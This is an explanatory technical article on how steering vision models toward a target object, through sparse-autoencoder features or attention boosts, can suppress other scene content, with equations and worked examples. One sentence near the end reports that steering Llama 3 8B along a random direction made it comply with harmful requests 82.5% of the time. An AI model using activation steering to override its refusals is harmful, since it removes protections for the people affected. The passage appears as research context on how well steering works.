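# How feature-level steering of vision models affects the rest of the scene

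## What does it mean to steer a vision model, and what is the context?

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a label, a caption or an answer to a question. Steering means changing the model's output without retraining it, by altering numbers inside the network while it processes an image. Steering usually has a target, which is the object, region or concept that someone wants to strengthen. The context is everything else visible in the image (other objects, background, written text and the relations between them). Strengthening the target may make the model report less of the context, and that possible side effect is the subject here. Few studies have tested it directly on cluttered scenes, so much of the case for it rests on related experiments and on the mathematics of the networks.

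The example throughout is an invented picture of a dog standing in a street, with a ball near its feet and a road sign and a cyclist behind it. The dog is the target, and the ball, sign, cyclist and street are the context.

### From image to answer

Image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into vectors, mostly follow the Vision Transformer design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The encoder cuts the picture into a grid of square patches. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel picture gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The encoder also puts an extra vector, the class token (CLS), at the front of the sequence. This token belongs to no patch, and after the last layer it serves as a summary of the whole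 image.

Information moves between patches through attention. At each layer, every position $i$ gets a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, all computed from its current vector. The attention weight of position $j$ for position $i$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Position $i$ then takes in the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ and adds it to what it already held. The weights for one position sum to one, so they are shares: if the dog's patches supply 0.6 of what the summary vector takes in at some step, 0.4 is left for the ball, the sign, the cyclist and the road. Each layer runs several of these computations side by side, with separate weights. In the second half of the network, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues found, most of them draw on patches from all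 over the image, so a late patch vector is no longer a record of its own patch alone.

The readout is the step that turns an encoder's vectors into an answer. It differs between models, and the difference matters a great deal for context. CLIP, the OpenAI model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs so that a picture and its own text receive vectors pointing in similar directions. To label a picture, a user puts each candidate label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}" and measures the cosine similarity between each text vector and the image vector. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned scale, which OpenAI capped at 100, and uses a softmax to turn them into probabilities that sum to one. At that cap, a lead of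 only 0.02 in cosine similarity makes one label about seven times as probable as another ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). CLIP may therefore give "dog" a much higher probability than "cyclist" for the street scene, although the image vector matches "cyclist" almost as well.

A vision-language model (VLM) writes text instead of picking from a list. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, the standard test bed. LLaVA takes the grid of patch vectors from a CLIP encoder (576 patches in LLaVA 1.5), maps each vector into the space of a language model's word vectors, and places the results before the user's question. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using attention to draw on the image, the question and the text so far. Because the language model receives the patch vectors and not just a summary vector, its caption may still mention a cyclist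 that the summary vector barely represents.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested which of those 576 vectors hold information about an object. They chose photographs from COCO, a standard collection with labelled objects, in which LLaVA 1.5 had correctly named a small object, and replaced some of the patch vectors with an average vector. Replacing the object's own patches and their immediate neighbours, about 33 on average, removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing the few unusually large vectors that some researchers suspect of storing global information removed it from only 5%. An object's information is therefore fairly local, at least in simple pictures like these, which each had fewer than four labelled objects. This gives some reason to hope that steering can strengthen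 the dog without affecting the cyclist.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A patch vector is a list of several hundred numbers or more, and a single number in it seldom stands for one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of one that responds to both cellphones and rulers. Researchers therefore look for features: directions in the space of activations (the network's internal vectors) that tend to be active when some recognisable thing is in the image. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such directions by learning to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues used in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), the SAE encodes a vector $x$ and decodes it again as follows:

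$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_j$ below, is that feature's direction. Training sets the matrices and offsets $b$ by minimising the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty drives most strengths to zero. Some SAEs enforce this directly by keeping only the $k$ largest strengths. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with two others.

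The "few entries" active at once can number in the hundreds. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 49,152 features on CLIP vectors of 768 numbers and found about 300 to 700 features active on a typical patch. In a space of 768 dimensions, 49,152 directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. The features also come without names. People call a feature "dog" after looking at the images that activate it most, or after matching it to words, and the name can be too narrow or wrong.

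To steer, a researcher encodes the vector, sets the chosen feature $k$ to a new strength $s$, and decodes. Stevens and colleagues also add back the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the vector that the SAE failed to capture. Since the decoder is linear, the whole procedure then reduces to

$$x' = x + (s - f_k(x))\,d_k$$

which is a push along one direction with everything else in the vector left in place. Not every method adds the error back. The procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* decodes the altered features and passes the result straight on, and it follows from the equations that whatever the SAE failed to capture disappears from every patch, whichever feature the researcher raises.

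That loss can be large. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP's summary vectors with SAE reconstructions of them, without any steering. With the smaller of two encoders, accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 20 or more on Tiny-ImageNet, two standard labelled image datasets. A test of context loss that uses the decode-only procedure should therefore use the model with the SAE inserted and no feature changed as its baseline, so that reconstruction error isn't mistaken for an effect of steering.

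### Four interventions that are easy to run together

To **raise a named feature**, someone picks a feature, such as the dog feature, and sets it to a chosen strength. Joseph and colleagues do this in CLIP on all patches at once, as does the LLaVA procedure just described, so the dog feature takes the same value on the cyclist's patches and on the asphalt as on the dog. (An SAE trained on CLIP works inside LLaVA because LLaVA's makers leave the CLIP encoder frozen during training, as the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains.) This method targets a concept without specifying a location. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) steers a CLIP encoder that was itself trained to have sparse features. Its main test boosts the features of a randomly chosen label and sets those of the true label to zero, so the true object's disappearance is intended and should not be counted as a side effect.

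**Raising whatever features are already active.** Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), the method of Chatzoudis and colleagues, needs no target. It multiplies all the active features of CLIP's summary vector by the same factor, adds the resulting change to the vector, and rescales the vector to its old length. They show that, before the rescaling, this amounts to

$$x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha(\hat{x} - x)$$

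where $b$ is close to the average vector of the training images and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. When the SAE reconstructs well the last term is small, and the method just pushes the image away from the average image. One could do nearly the same without any features. VS2 improved CLIP's accuracy by up to 4.12 points. A variant that favoured features typical of similar images with the right label gained up to 21.44, but it was given the true labels of those similar images. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the features that matter most for reconstructing a vector need not be the useful ones for the task. Both figures come from tests in which each picture has one correct label, so they carry no information about a second object.

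**Raising attention weights** changes how much the model draws from certain patches without changing their content. *Attention to details, logits to truth* (2026), for instance, refocuses a VLM's attention on the image patches that best match the text, to reduce false statements about the picture. The evidence is mixed on whether attention indicates what the model has recognised. *AdaIAT* (2026) compared real and invented objects in LLaVA's captions and found that real ones drew up to about 1.5 times as much attention to the image. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found comparable amounts for both. The two results need not conflict, since *AdaIAT* displays layers 5 to 18 and *Same Attention, Different Truths* measured layers 20 to 27. But a patch can clearly be salient (receive high attention) even when the model is wrong about what is there.

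An experimenter can also edit the picture, brightening the dog's region or dimming the rest. This is not steering by the definition used here, because it changes the network's input without intervening in the network.

Only raising a named feature is feature-level control in the strict sense, because a person selects the feature and sets its value. VS2 operates on features without selecting a particular one. The attention and brightening methods select a place and strengthen everything in it, including the bit of ball in front of the dog's paw. They are still relevant because they also strengthen one part of a scene and leave a model to describe the rest. If captions stop mentioning the cyclist when attention shifts to the dog, then a shift of emphasis is enough to make that model omit content. A separate test is needed to show whether a push along the dog direction does the same.

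### Measuring context loss

Context loss is the fall, caused by steering, in how often a model correctly reports visible content other than the target. Measuring it takes images that contain the target and at least one other labelled object. Run the model on each image with and without steering and count the labelled non-target objects it reports. The share it reports is its recall on the context, and

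$$\text{context loss} = R_{\text{unsteered}} - R_{\text{steered}}$$

This loss should be reported alongside the gain on the target, which is the rise in how often the model reports the dog. Steering that is too weak to change anything causes no loss, so a reader who sees only the loss would mistake it for a success.

Suppose the unsteered caption of the street scene mentions the cyclist and the road sign. With the dog feature raised, the caption mentions the dog, the cyclist and a leash that isn't in the picture. The caption has gained the target but lost the sign, so recall on the context falls from two in three to one in three. The invented leash lowers precision (the share of mentioned objects that are really there) but doesn't affect recall. The ball, the third context object, was missing from both captions, so steering did not remove it. The unsteered model may already favour the dominant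 object.

This literature focuses mostly on invented objects, but counting them does not show how many real objects a model leaves out. In the captions that LLaVA wrote for 10,000 COCO images, *AdaIAT* counted 22,015 mentions of real objects and 9,473 of invented ones, so about 30% of the object mentions were false. Neither count includes the labelled objects that the captions left out. Omissions can also fall while inventions rise. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) reports that a model recognised more objects but also invented more when training gave more weight to the words that depend most positively on the image. That study retrained the model rather than steering it, but a steering study that reports only its rate of inventions would also miss any change in omissions.

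General damage to the output is harder to separate from the effect of the steered feature. At a high enough strength, the caption may degenerate into "dog dog dog" and no longer mention the cyclist. Joseph and colleagues found features in CLIP that, at full strength, spread probability over hundreds or thousands of unrelated words, and they suspect that such steering pushes the activations outside the range the network normally handles. A sensible control is to raise an unrelated feature by the same amount. If the cyclist disappears just as often, the loss isn't specific to the dog feature. It also helps to repeat the measurement at several strengths, to see whether the cyclist disappears while the captions still read well or only once they become incoherent.

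Comparing recall before and after steering can also hide cases where one object replaces another. If steering removes the sign from the caption and adds the ball, recall stays the same even though the model no longer reports the sign. Neo and colleagues avoid this by counting the correct identifications that become wrong. A steering study can do the same for every non-target object and separately count the objects that are newly found.

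The measured effect of steering also depends on the readout. When Neo and colleagues replaced an object's patches and their neighbours, the object dropped out of 72% of the descriptions, but the answer to "Is there a [object] in this image?" changed from yes to no in only 51% of cases. A caption can leave out a cyclist that the model would confirm if asked. Steering might also make a model more likely to answer yes, or no, to any question, so a test needs questions about absent objects too. CLIP's single label is poorly suited to these tests because it names one object however many are present, so a study using CLIP has to record the similarity for each object separately. A readout that labels every patch is far better suited. Stevens and colleagues used one when they suppressed a "sand" feature in another encoder, DINOv2, and the patches without sand kept their labels. However, they showed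 this in example images without measuring how often it happened, and suppressing a feature is a different operation from strengthening one.

Labelled objects are only part of the context. Recall over a list of objects does not measure whether the model can still read the words on the sign or recognize that the cyclist is heading towards the dog. Testing these abilities requires questions written for the purpose.

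## How can strengthening one object weaken the rest of the scene?

Strengthening the dog feature can make the cyclist drop out of the model's answer, even though it adds something to a vector and takes nothing away. Five mechanisms can cause this kind of loss. The formulas below follow from how the networks compute, but the numbers for the street scene are invented for illustration. Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models, which use the same kind of attention and vectors but do not process images.

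### Attention weights are shares

Suppose the dog's patches together hold a share $a$ of one position's attention, and steering multiplies their unnormalised weight (the exponential on top of the attention formula) by $m$. The total is then $1+(m-1)a$ times what it was, and the softmax divides everything by it:

$$a' = \frac{ma}{1+(m-1)a}, \qquad b' = \frac{b}{1+(m-1)a}$$

where $b$ is the share of any other patch.

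If each object in the street scene has one patch, with scores of 2 for the dog, 1 for the ball, 1 for the sign and 0 for the cyclist, the softmax gives the dog a 53% share and the cyclist 7.2%. With the dog's multiplier set to $m = 4$, their shares become 82% and 2.8%. The cyclist loses more than half of its share even though its score hasn't changed. The shares of the ball and the sign are multiplied by the same factor, 0.38, so the order among the context objects doesn't change. This factor depends heavily on the dog's initial share. If the dog had started at only 5%, the same multiplier would have left every other patch with 87% of its old share. Boosting an object therefore reduces the context's share most when that object is already salient.

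The published methods differ mainly in how they express the multiplier $m$. PASTA, which *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced for language models, multiplies the attention weights of everything outside the highlighted text by a small number $\alpha$. After renormalisation, this is the same as multiplying the highlighted text's weights by $1/\alpha$, and *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) proves that it is also the same as adding $\log \alpha$ to the scores of everything else. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues add a constant $B$ to the target's scores, so $m = e^B$. When they ran PASTA for comparison, they used its usual $\alpha$ of 0.01, a multiplier of 100, which is enough to raise a target's share of attention from 5% to 84% in every attention head (one of the parallel attention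 computations in a layer) that PASTA steers.

Boosting the whole image can have a similar effect. A common method adds $\alpha|A|$ to the score $A$ of every image patch, which raises high scores more than scores near zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the street scores become 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the cyclist's share of these four patches falls from 7.2% to 3.3%, although nobody chose a target. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Attention Never Fades* that this method keeps a model's attention almost static during captioning and lowers recall.

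Guardieiro and colleagues give an example of this loss in text. They told Llama 3 8B to sound sad (the target) and asked it how it defines art (the context). SpotLight, a method that raises the instruction's share of attention towards a set minimum, produced a sad answer about art at a setting of 0.2. At 0.4 the reply expressed only sadness and ignored the question, though it was no less fluent. Their own method still produced an answer to the question with a multiplier of 19, so a large multiplier does not by itself make the model ignore the context.

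Residual connections limit the damage by adding each layer's attention output to what a position already held, so the summary vector keeps whatever it gathered about the cyclist in earlier layers. In the simplified model that Guardieiro and colleagues analyse, the old state also passes through in full, and only the new contribution from the context shrinks. Each layer also sums the outputs of its heads, as Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, so an unsteered head can still supply information about the cyclist.

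The extra attention can come from "sink" tokens instead of the context. Transformers often give these tokens a lot of attention whatever they contain. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls the softmax zero-sum, but it also describes methods that move attention from sinks to more meaningful regions. One of them, AttnReal, takes attention from words the model has already written and gives it to the image. If the dog gains 0.1 and a sink loses 0.1, the cyclist's share does not change. To test whether losing attention makes the cyclist disappear, researchers can raise the dog's attention by the same amount in two runs, taking it from all the other tokens in the first and only from the sink in the second. If the cyclist disappears only in the first run, its lost share of attention was the cause.

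### Rescaling shrinks what steering did not touch

Split a vector of length one into a target part $p$ and a context part $q$ at right angles, so that $p^2 + q^2 = 1$. Multiply the target part by $g$ and bring the vector back to its old length. The context part becomes

$$q' = \frac{q}{\sqrt{g^2p^2+q^2}}$$

Suppose a vector of length 1 has a target part of 0.8 and, at right angles to it, a context part of 0.6. Doubling the target part to 1.6 increases the vector's length to 1.71. Rescaling the vector to its original length then reduces the context part from 0.6 to 0.35.

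Visual Sparse Steering rescales vectors explicitly, but omitting that step would not help with CLIP, because cosine similarity divides by length anyway. Transformers also rescale vectors internally. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that layer normalisation, a standard step between computations, first sets each vector's length to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. For a CLIP vector of 768 numbers, that is about 28, regardless of its original length.

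Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the effect of length in seven language models. They write the direction of a steered vector as

$$\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v$$

where $s$ is the target direction, $v$ is the direction of everything else and $\gamma$ sets the strength. At $\gamma = 0.7$, everything else is left with 0.71 of the length. Letting the whole vector grow to 1.2 times its old length at that setting improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The steered behaviour hardly changed. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves less capacity for other information.

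That explanation is plausible but unproven. Lengthening the vector scales the target and the remainder by the same factor, so a layer that first normalises its input works with the same values as before. The benefit must then have another cause, perhaps that what later layers add changes a longer vector less. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the model has dropped a particular piece of content.

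Rescaling applies to each vector separately, so raising the dog feature only on the dog's patches leaves the proportions within the cyclist's patches unchanged, at least in that layer. Rescaling is more likely to weaken other objects in the summary vector, because that vector has to represent the whole scene. The Vision Transformer also normalises only the copy of a vector that enters each computation, while the residual connection carries the original forward without rescaling it.

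If this mechanism is at work, the dot product with the cyclist direction should stay at 0.6 while the cosine falls to 0.35, and the cosines for the ball and the sign should fall by the same factor. A control that pushes in a random direction should match the change in the vector's length as well as the size of the push. Doubling the dog part is a push of length 0.8, but a push of that length at right angles to the whole vector lengthens it less, so the cosine for the context part falls only to 0.47.

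### A forced choice lowers every other label

Suppose CLIP computes similarities between an image and four labels, getting 0.27 for "dog", 0.25 for both "ball" and "road sign", and 0.24 for "cyclist". At CLIP's maximum scale of 100, the softmax gives the dog 76% and the cyclist 3.8%. If the dog's similarity rises to 0.29 and the others stay the same, the dog gets 96% and the cyclist 0.6%, although the image vector matches "cyclist" exactly as well as before.

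The arithmetic is the same as for attention. If steering raises the dog's score by $\delta$ (here 2, after scaling), every other probability shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{1}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\,p_{\text{dog}}}$$

Some of the apparent weakening of the rest of the scene therefore comes from the readout, not the encoder. Joseph and colleagues use a softmax over about 5,000 words, so a feature that pushes the probability of "dragon" towards one must push the probabilities of all the other words towards zero, whatever else the image vector still contains.

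A readout that compares each object's similarity with its own threshold has no such effect, because the dog's score does not enter the decision about the cyclist. Captioning is an intermediate case. The language model uses a softmax to choose each word, so it may choose "dog" over "cyclist" at one point and still mention the cyclist a sentence later, unless the caption ends first.

The ratio between two context labels helps distinguish this mechanism from rescaling. In the example, the cyclist is 0.37 times as probable as the sign before and after steering. If rescaling had halved both of their similarities, the gap between them would also have halved, and the ratio would have risen to 0.61. A better test is to keep the steered image vector and change only the readout. If the cyclist reappears when each label gets a separate yes/no decision, steering had not removed it from the vector.

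### Overlapping features move together

The mechanisms so far weaken all of the context at once. Overlap between features is more selective, and it can strengthen some objects while it weakens others. Recall that an SAE computes the strength of feature $j$ with a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, here $w_j$, and writes feature $k$ back along the direction $d_k$. If steering adds $\alpha d_k$ to the vector, feature $j$ becomes

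$$f_j(x+\alpha d_k) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_j \cdot (x-b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc},j} + \alpha\, w_j \cdot d_k\big)$$

When $\alpha$ is positive, feature $j$ tends to rise if $w_j \cdot d_k$ is positive and to fall if it is negative. If the dot product is zero, the feature does not change.

For example, if the cyclist feature has strength 1 and we raise the dog feature by 5, a product of −0.2 reduces the cyclist feature to 0, while a product of +0.2 doubles it to 2. On a patch with no cyclist, the same +0.2 could switch the cyclist feature on and add a cyclist to the model's output that isn't in the image.

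*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the rule, in which the shift is about $\alpha$ times the cosine between the two features' directions. To look for its effect in language models, Khan and colleagues measured how hard they had to push a feature before refusals rose by 10 percentage points. Features with close neighbours generally needed weaker pushes. The rank correlation between crowding and the push required reached −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but lay between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. Khan and colleagues think the push also raises the neighbours, which help produce the refusal. The result fits the overlap rule but doesn't show that other content suffers, because they left side effects for later work.

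Near-orthogonality protects other visual features well only when the push on one feature is moderate. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical absolute cosine of about 0.036, so a push of 5 would usually shift another feature by less than 0.2. At strength 150, which Joseph and colleagues treat as the maximum in CLIP, the typical shift would be above 5.

Feature directions in real dictionaries aren't random. Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary with 32,000 features on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. Most pairs of features overlapped little, but a noticeable fraction formed tight clusters, and some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts. Raising "white shirt" on a patch would lower "black shirt" there by almost as much. By contrast, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports low correlation between the features of its own DINOv2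 dictionary. A dictionary with a low average correlation can still have a few strong overlaps, which matter if one of them links the target to something else in the picture.

It is hard to guess which features these will be, so finding them requires computing the products of their directions. Fel and colleagues found only a weak relation between how often two features are active together and how closely their directions align ($r = 0.28$). Dogs and balls, for example, may often appear together without having closely aligned directions.

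Even the products predict only the immediate change, before later layers have acted on it. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) measures the eventual change in a language model by comparing each feature's average strength in outputs with and without steering. In one hand-picked example, steering with a feature associated with months mainly changed other features, and the model wrote the digits of years. The same comparison would work on a set of street scenes.

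If overlap weakened the cyclist feature, the changes across context features should follow the sign and size of $w_j \cdot d_k$, and some objects should get stronger. A random push of the same length should not reproduce that pattern. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest strengths need an extra check, because the cyclist feature can be set to zero when other features rise above it, even if its own score hasn't changed.

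### Writing the target where it is absent

Setting a feature to the same strength on every patch, as the CLIP and LLaVA methods do, puts most of the change outside the target. Suppose a dog covers 20 of an image's 196 patches, and the dog feature has strength 8 on those patches and 0 elsewhere. Setting it to 10 everywhere changes each dog patch by 2 and each of the other 176 patches by 10, so about 98% of the total change falls outside the dog.

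Setting the feature to the same strength on every patch also removes information about where the dog is. A key vector is a linear function of the patch's normalised vector, so, ignoring the normalisation, the feature adds the same constant to every attention score, and the softmax cancels it. The feature can therefore no longer direct attention towards the dog, and attention to the dog has to depend on other features.

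Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 that are active everywhere in an image except on a particular object, such as a rabbit, and become inactive when the object is removed. These were among the three most important features for several ImageNet classes. An encoder with such features represents a dog partly through the contrast between the dog's patches and the rest, so a dog signal on every patch conflicts with that contrast. The later layers then receive combinations of features that real images rarely or never produce.

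Guardieiro and colleagues found that direct changes to a language model's activations made its text repetitive as the strength rose, whereas SpotLight, which changes attention, produced fluent text that didn't address the question. They suspect a similar cause: direct changes push activations outside their usual range, while changing attention mostly reweights information the model already has. Here the residual connection makes the problem worse because it carries the added signal into every later layer.

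The same push can also disturb some positions more than others. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) added a push of length 1,000 at every token position of a Qwen language model. Based on the average length of the prompt's vectors, this should have made vectors about 1.18 times as long, but the measured ratio was 1.57 because the vectors of the generated words were only about half as long as the prompt's. In an image encoder, too, a push that is small relative to one patch's vector may be much larger relative to a shorter vector at another patch.

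These problems don't arise when a method steers only the dog's patches and keeps the feature within its natural range, although the change can still spread through attention in later layers. A useful test is therefore to steer the dog's patches alone, then all patches at the same strength. If the cyclist disappears only when all patches are steered, the signal added to the other patches caused the loss. A readout that labels each patch can then show the kind of damage. Cyclist patches labeled "dog" suggest overwriting, while a mix of wrong labels suggests activations that the later layers cannot handle.

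A third run should add a random direction to all patches, because simply disturbing the model can look like successful steering. When Guardieiro and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B comply with harmful requests, a random direction succeeded 82.5% of the time, more often than any method designed for the purpose.

### Several mechanisms at once

A single CLIP experiment can combine most of these effects, and their sizes can be very different. The earlier image vector had similarities of 0.27 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cyclist". If we treat the two directions as orthogonal, which is a simplification, doubling the dog part makes the vector only 1.10 times as long, because the dog was a small part of it. After division by the new length, the dog's similarity is 0.49 and the cyclist's is 0.22, so the cyclist keeps about 90% of its similarity. But at a scale of 100, the softmax makes "cyclist" less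 than a hundred-billionth as probable as "dog". Someone who recorded only probabilities would conclude that the cyclist had been erased, although nearly all of the drop came from the softmax making the labels compete.

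## What did early experiments on attention in image classifiers find?

Between 2014 and 2023, before sparse autoencoders became a common tool for steering vision models, several groups steered image classifiers by imitating attention in the brain. They drew on the neuroscience finding that when an animal looks for something, neurons that respond to it tend to become more active, and neurons that respond most to other things tend to become less active.

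These experiments used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a map of how strongly every place matches its pattern. "Attention" in these studies means multiplying a filter's whole map by a number. In the studies that chose a target, the multipliers don't have to add up to a fixed total, unlike a transformer's attention weights, so raising one need not lower the others. The method is closer to raising a feature on all patches at once than to transformer attention, although a filter need not correspond to anything a person would name.

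In *Deep Networks with Internal Selective Attention through Feedback Connections* (2014), Stollenga, Masci and colleagues ran each picture through a network five times, with a learned rule reweighting the filters between passes. The rule kept the average multiplier at 1, so raising some filters meant lowering others. The error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, fell from 9.61% to 9.22%. Each picture had a single correct label, and nobody chose a target for the network to detect. Researchers did so in the later studies, and measured false reports of the target as well as correct ones.

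### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and bias

Suppose a classifier has to say whether a street photograph contains a dog, and we test it on 100 photographs with a dog and 100 without. The hit rate $H$ is the share of dog photographs in which it reports a dog. The false alarm rate $F$ is the share of the other photographs in which it also reports one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such tasks, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, $d'$, and a measure of bias, the criterion $c$:

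$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A higher $d'$ means that the classifier separates the two kinds of photograph better. A lower $c$ means that it answers "dog" more readily, whether or not there is one. With invented numbers:

| Gain on dog filters | Hit rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
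|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Moderate | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| Strong | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |

With strong steering, the model finds the most dogs but is worse at telling photographs with dogs from those without than it is with no steering. Someone who looked only at hits would choose the strong setting. The table has no data on the cyclist because both measures cover only reports of dogs.

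### The cost of a stronger gain

Luo, Roads and Love (2021), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced this trade-off across a range of strengths. They used VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, and inserted 512 multipliers after its fourth block of layers, one for each filter there. A multiplier starts at 1, cannot fall below zero and applies equally at every location. Luo and colleagues trained the multipliers for one target class at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged. The strength $\alpha$ sets how much each training picture counts:

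$$\text{loss}_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}_i & \text{if picture } i \text{ shows the target} \\ \dfrac{1-\alpha}{999}\,\mathrm{CE}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_i$, the cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. At $\alpha = 0.001$ all classes count equally. At 0.5 the target counts as much as the other 999 classes combined. At 0.999 a given error on a target picture costs about a million times as much as the same error on any other picture, and at 1 the other pictures don't count at all. A network that answered "dog" to everything would then achieve a perfect loss. The neglect of other classes is therefore partly built into the training objective, which is not true of raising a dog feature in an SAE.

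Luo and colleagues trained multipliers for 200 target classes at five strengths (the four above and 0.002), 1,000 sets in all. They tested each set on three kinds of image:

- standard ImageNet photographs
- blended images, each made by overlaying two photographs
- natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, such as a dragonfly that one network labelled a banana

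Half of the test images contained the target. The network's most probable label counted as its answer.

Hits and false alarms both rose with attention strength on all three kinds of image, and the criterion $c$ fell steadily. Sensitivity peaked at $\alpha = 0.5$ each time. The advantage over the next-best strength was clearest on standard images ($t = 10.2$ across the 200 classes), followed by blended ($t = 5.3$) and adversarial ones ($t = 4.4$). Dividing by $\sqrt{200}$ gives average advantages of about 0.72, 0.37 and 0.31 standard deviations of the per-class differences. A moderate strength was therefore better on average, but probably not for every class.

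The peak's location is less certain than its existence, partly because Luo and colleagues tested no values between 0.002 and 0.5, or between 0.5 and 0.999. The location also depends on the scoring rule. In the preprint of the same title, Luo, Roads and Love (2020) counted the target as reported if it was among the five most probable labels, and sensitivity on the adversarial images peaked at 0.999.

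Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system model*, had already found a similar pattern in VGG-16 without training any multipliers. For each filter they computed a tuning value $f$, the filter's average response to the target category minus its average response to all categories, in standard deviations. They then multiplied the filter's activity by

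$$1 + \beta f$$

where $\beta$ is the steering strength. At $\beta = 0.75$, roughly where performance peaked in the later layers, a filter with a typical tuning value of 0.38 became 28.5% more active, and one with a value of −0.38 became 28.5% less active. When they applied a modest gain at the last convolutional layer, correct detections rose substantially for most categories and false ones only a little. With stronger gains the false detections caught up, and overall performance eventually fell.

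The improvement at moderate strength came from more than a greater tendency to answer yes. When Lindsay and Miller lowered the classifiers' thresholds instead of applying gain, hits rose less for the same increase in false alarms. Luo and colleagues' 512 multipliers gave higher sensitivity than retraining the 4,096,000 weights in VGG-16's final layer for the same goals. Changing the middle or late layers evidently altered what information reached the readout.

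Both methods turn some filters down while turning others up, which can also affect the objects around the target. Under Lindsay and Miller's formula, a filter that responds to wheels, and less than average to dogs, would respond less to a bicycle in the same picture when the target is dogs. Luo and colleagues found that higher strengths set more multipliers to exactly zero. VGG-16 has no residual connections to carry the old signal around a zeroed filter, so later layers lose anything that only this filter detects, everywhere in the picture. This loss follows from the design, but neither study tested how many other objects become unrecognisable as a result.

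A filter's tuning, meaning how strongly it responds to different categories, was also an unreliable guide to which filters to raise. Lindsay and Miller calculated how raising each filter's activity would change the network's answer, and found that raising some filters that responded strongly to a category would make the network less likely to report it. In the early and middle layers, choosing gains by tuning worked poorly, and choosing them by their effect on the answer worked better. Similarly, if someone names a feature "dog" after looking at the images that activate it, raising that feature won't necessarily make the model report a dog.

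### Two pictures at once

Luo and colleagues made each blended image by halving the pixel values of two photographs, such as one of a Japanese spaniel and one of a tabby cat, and adding them together. Of their three image sets, this one is the closest to a cluttered scene, because both animals are present and both labels are correct. With the gain set for spaniels, the answer "spaniel" counted as a hit if the blend contained a spaniel and as a false alarm if it didn't.

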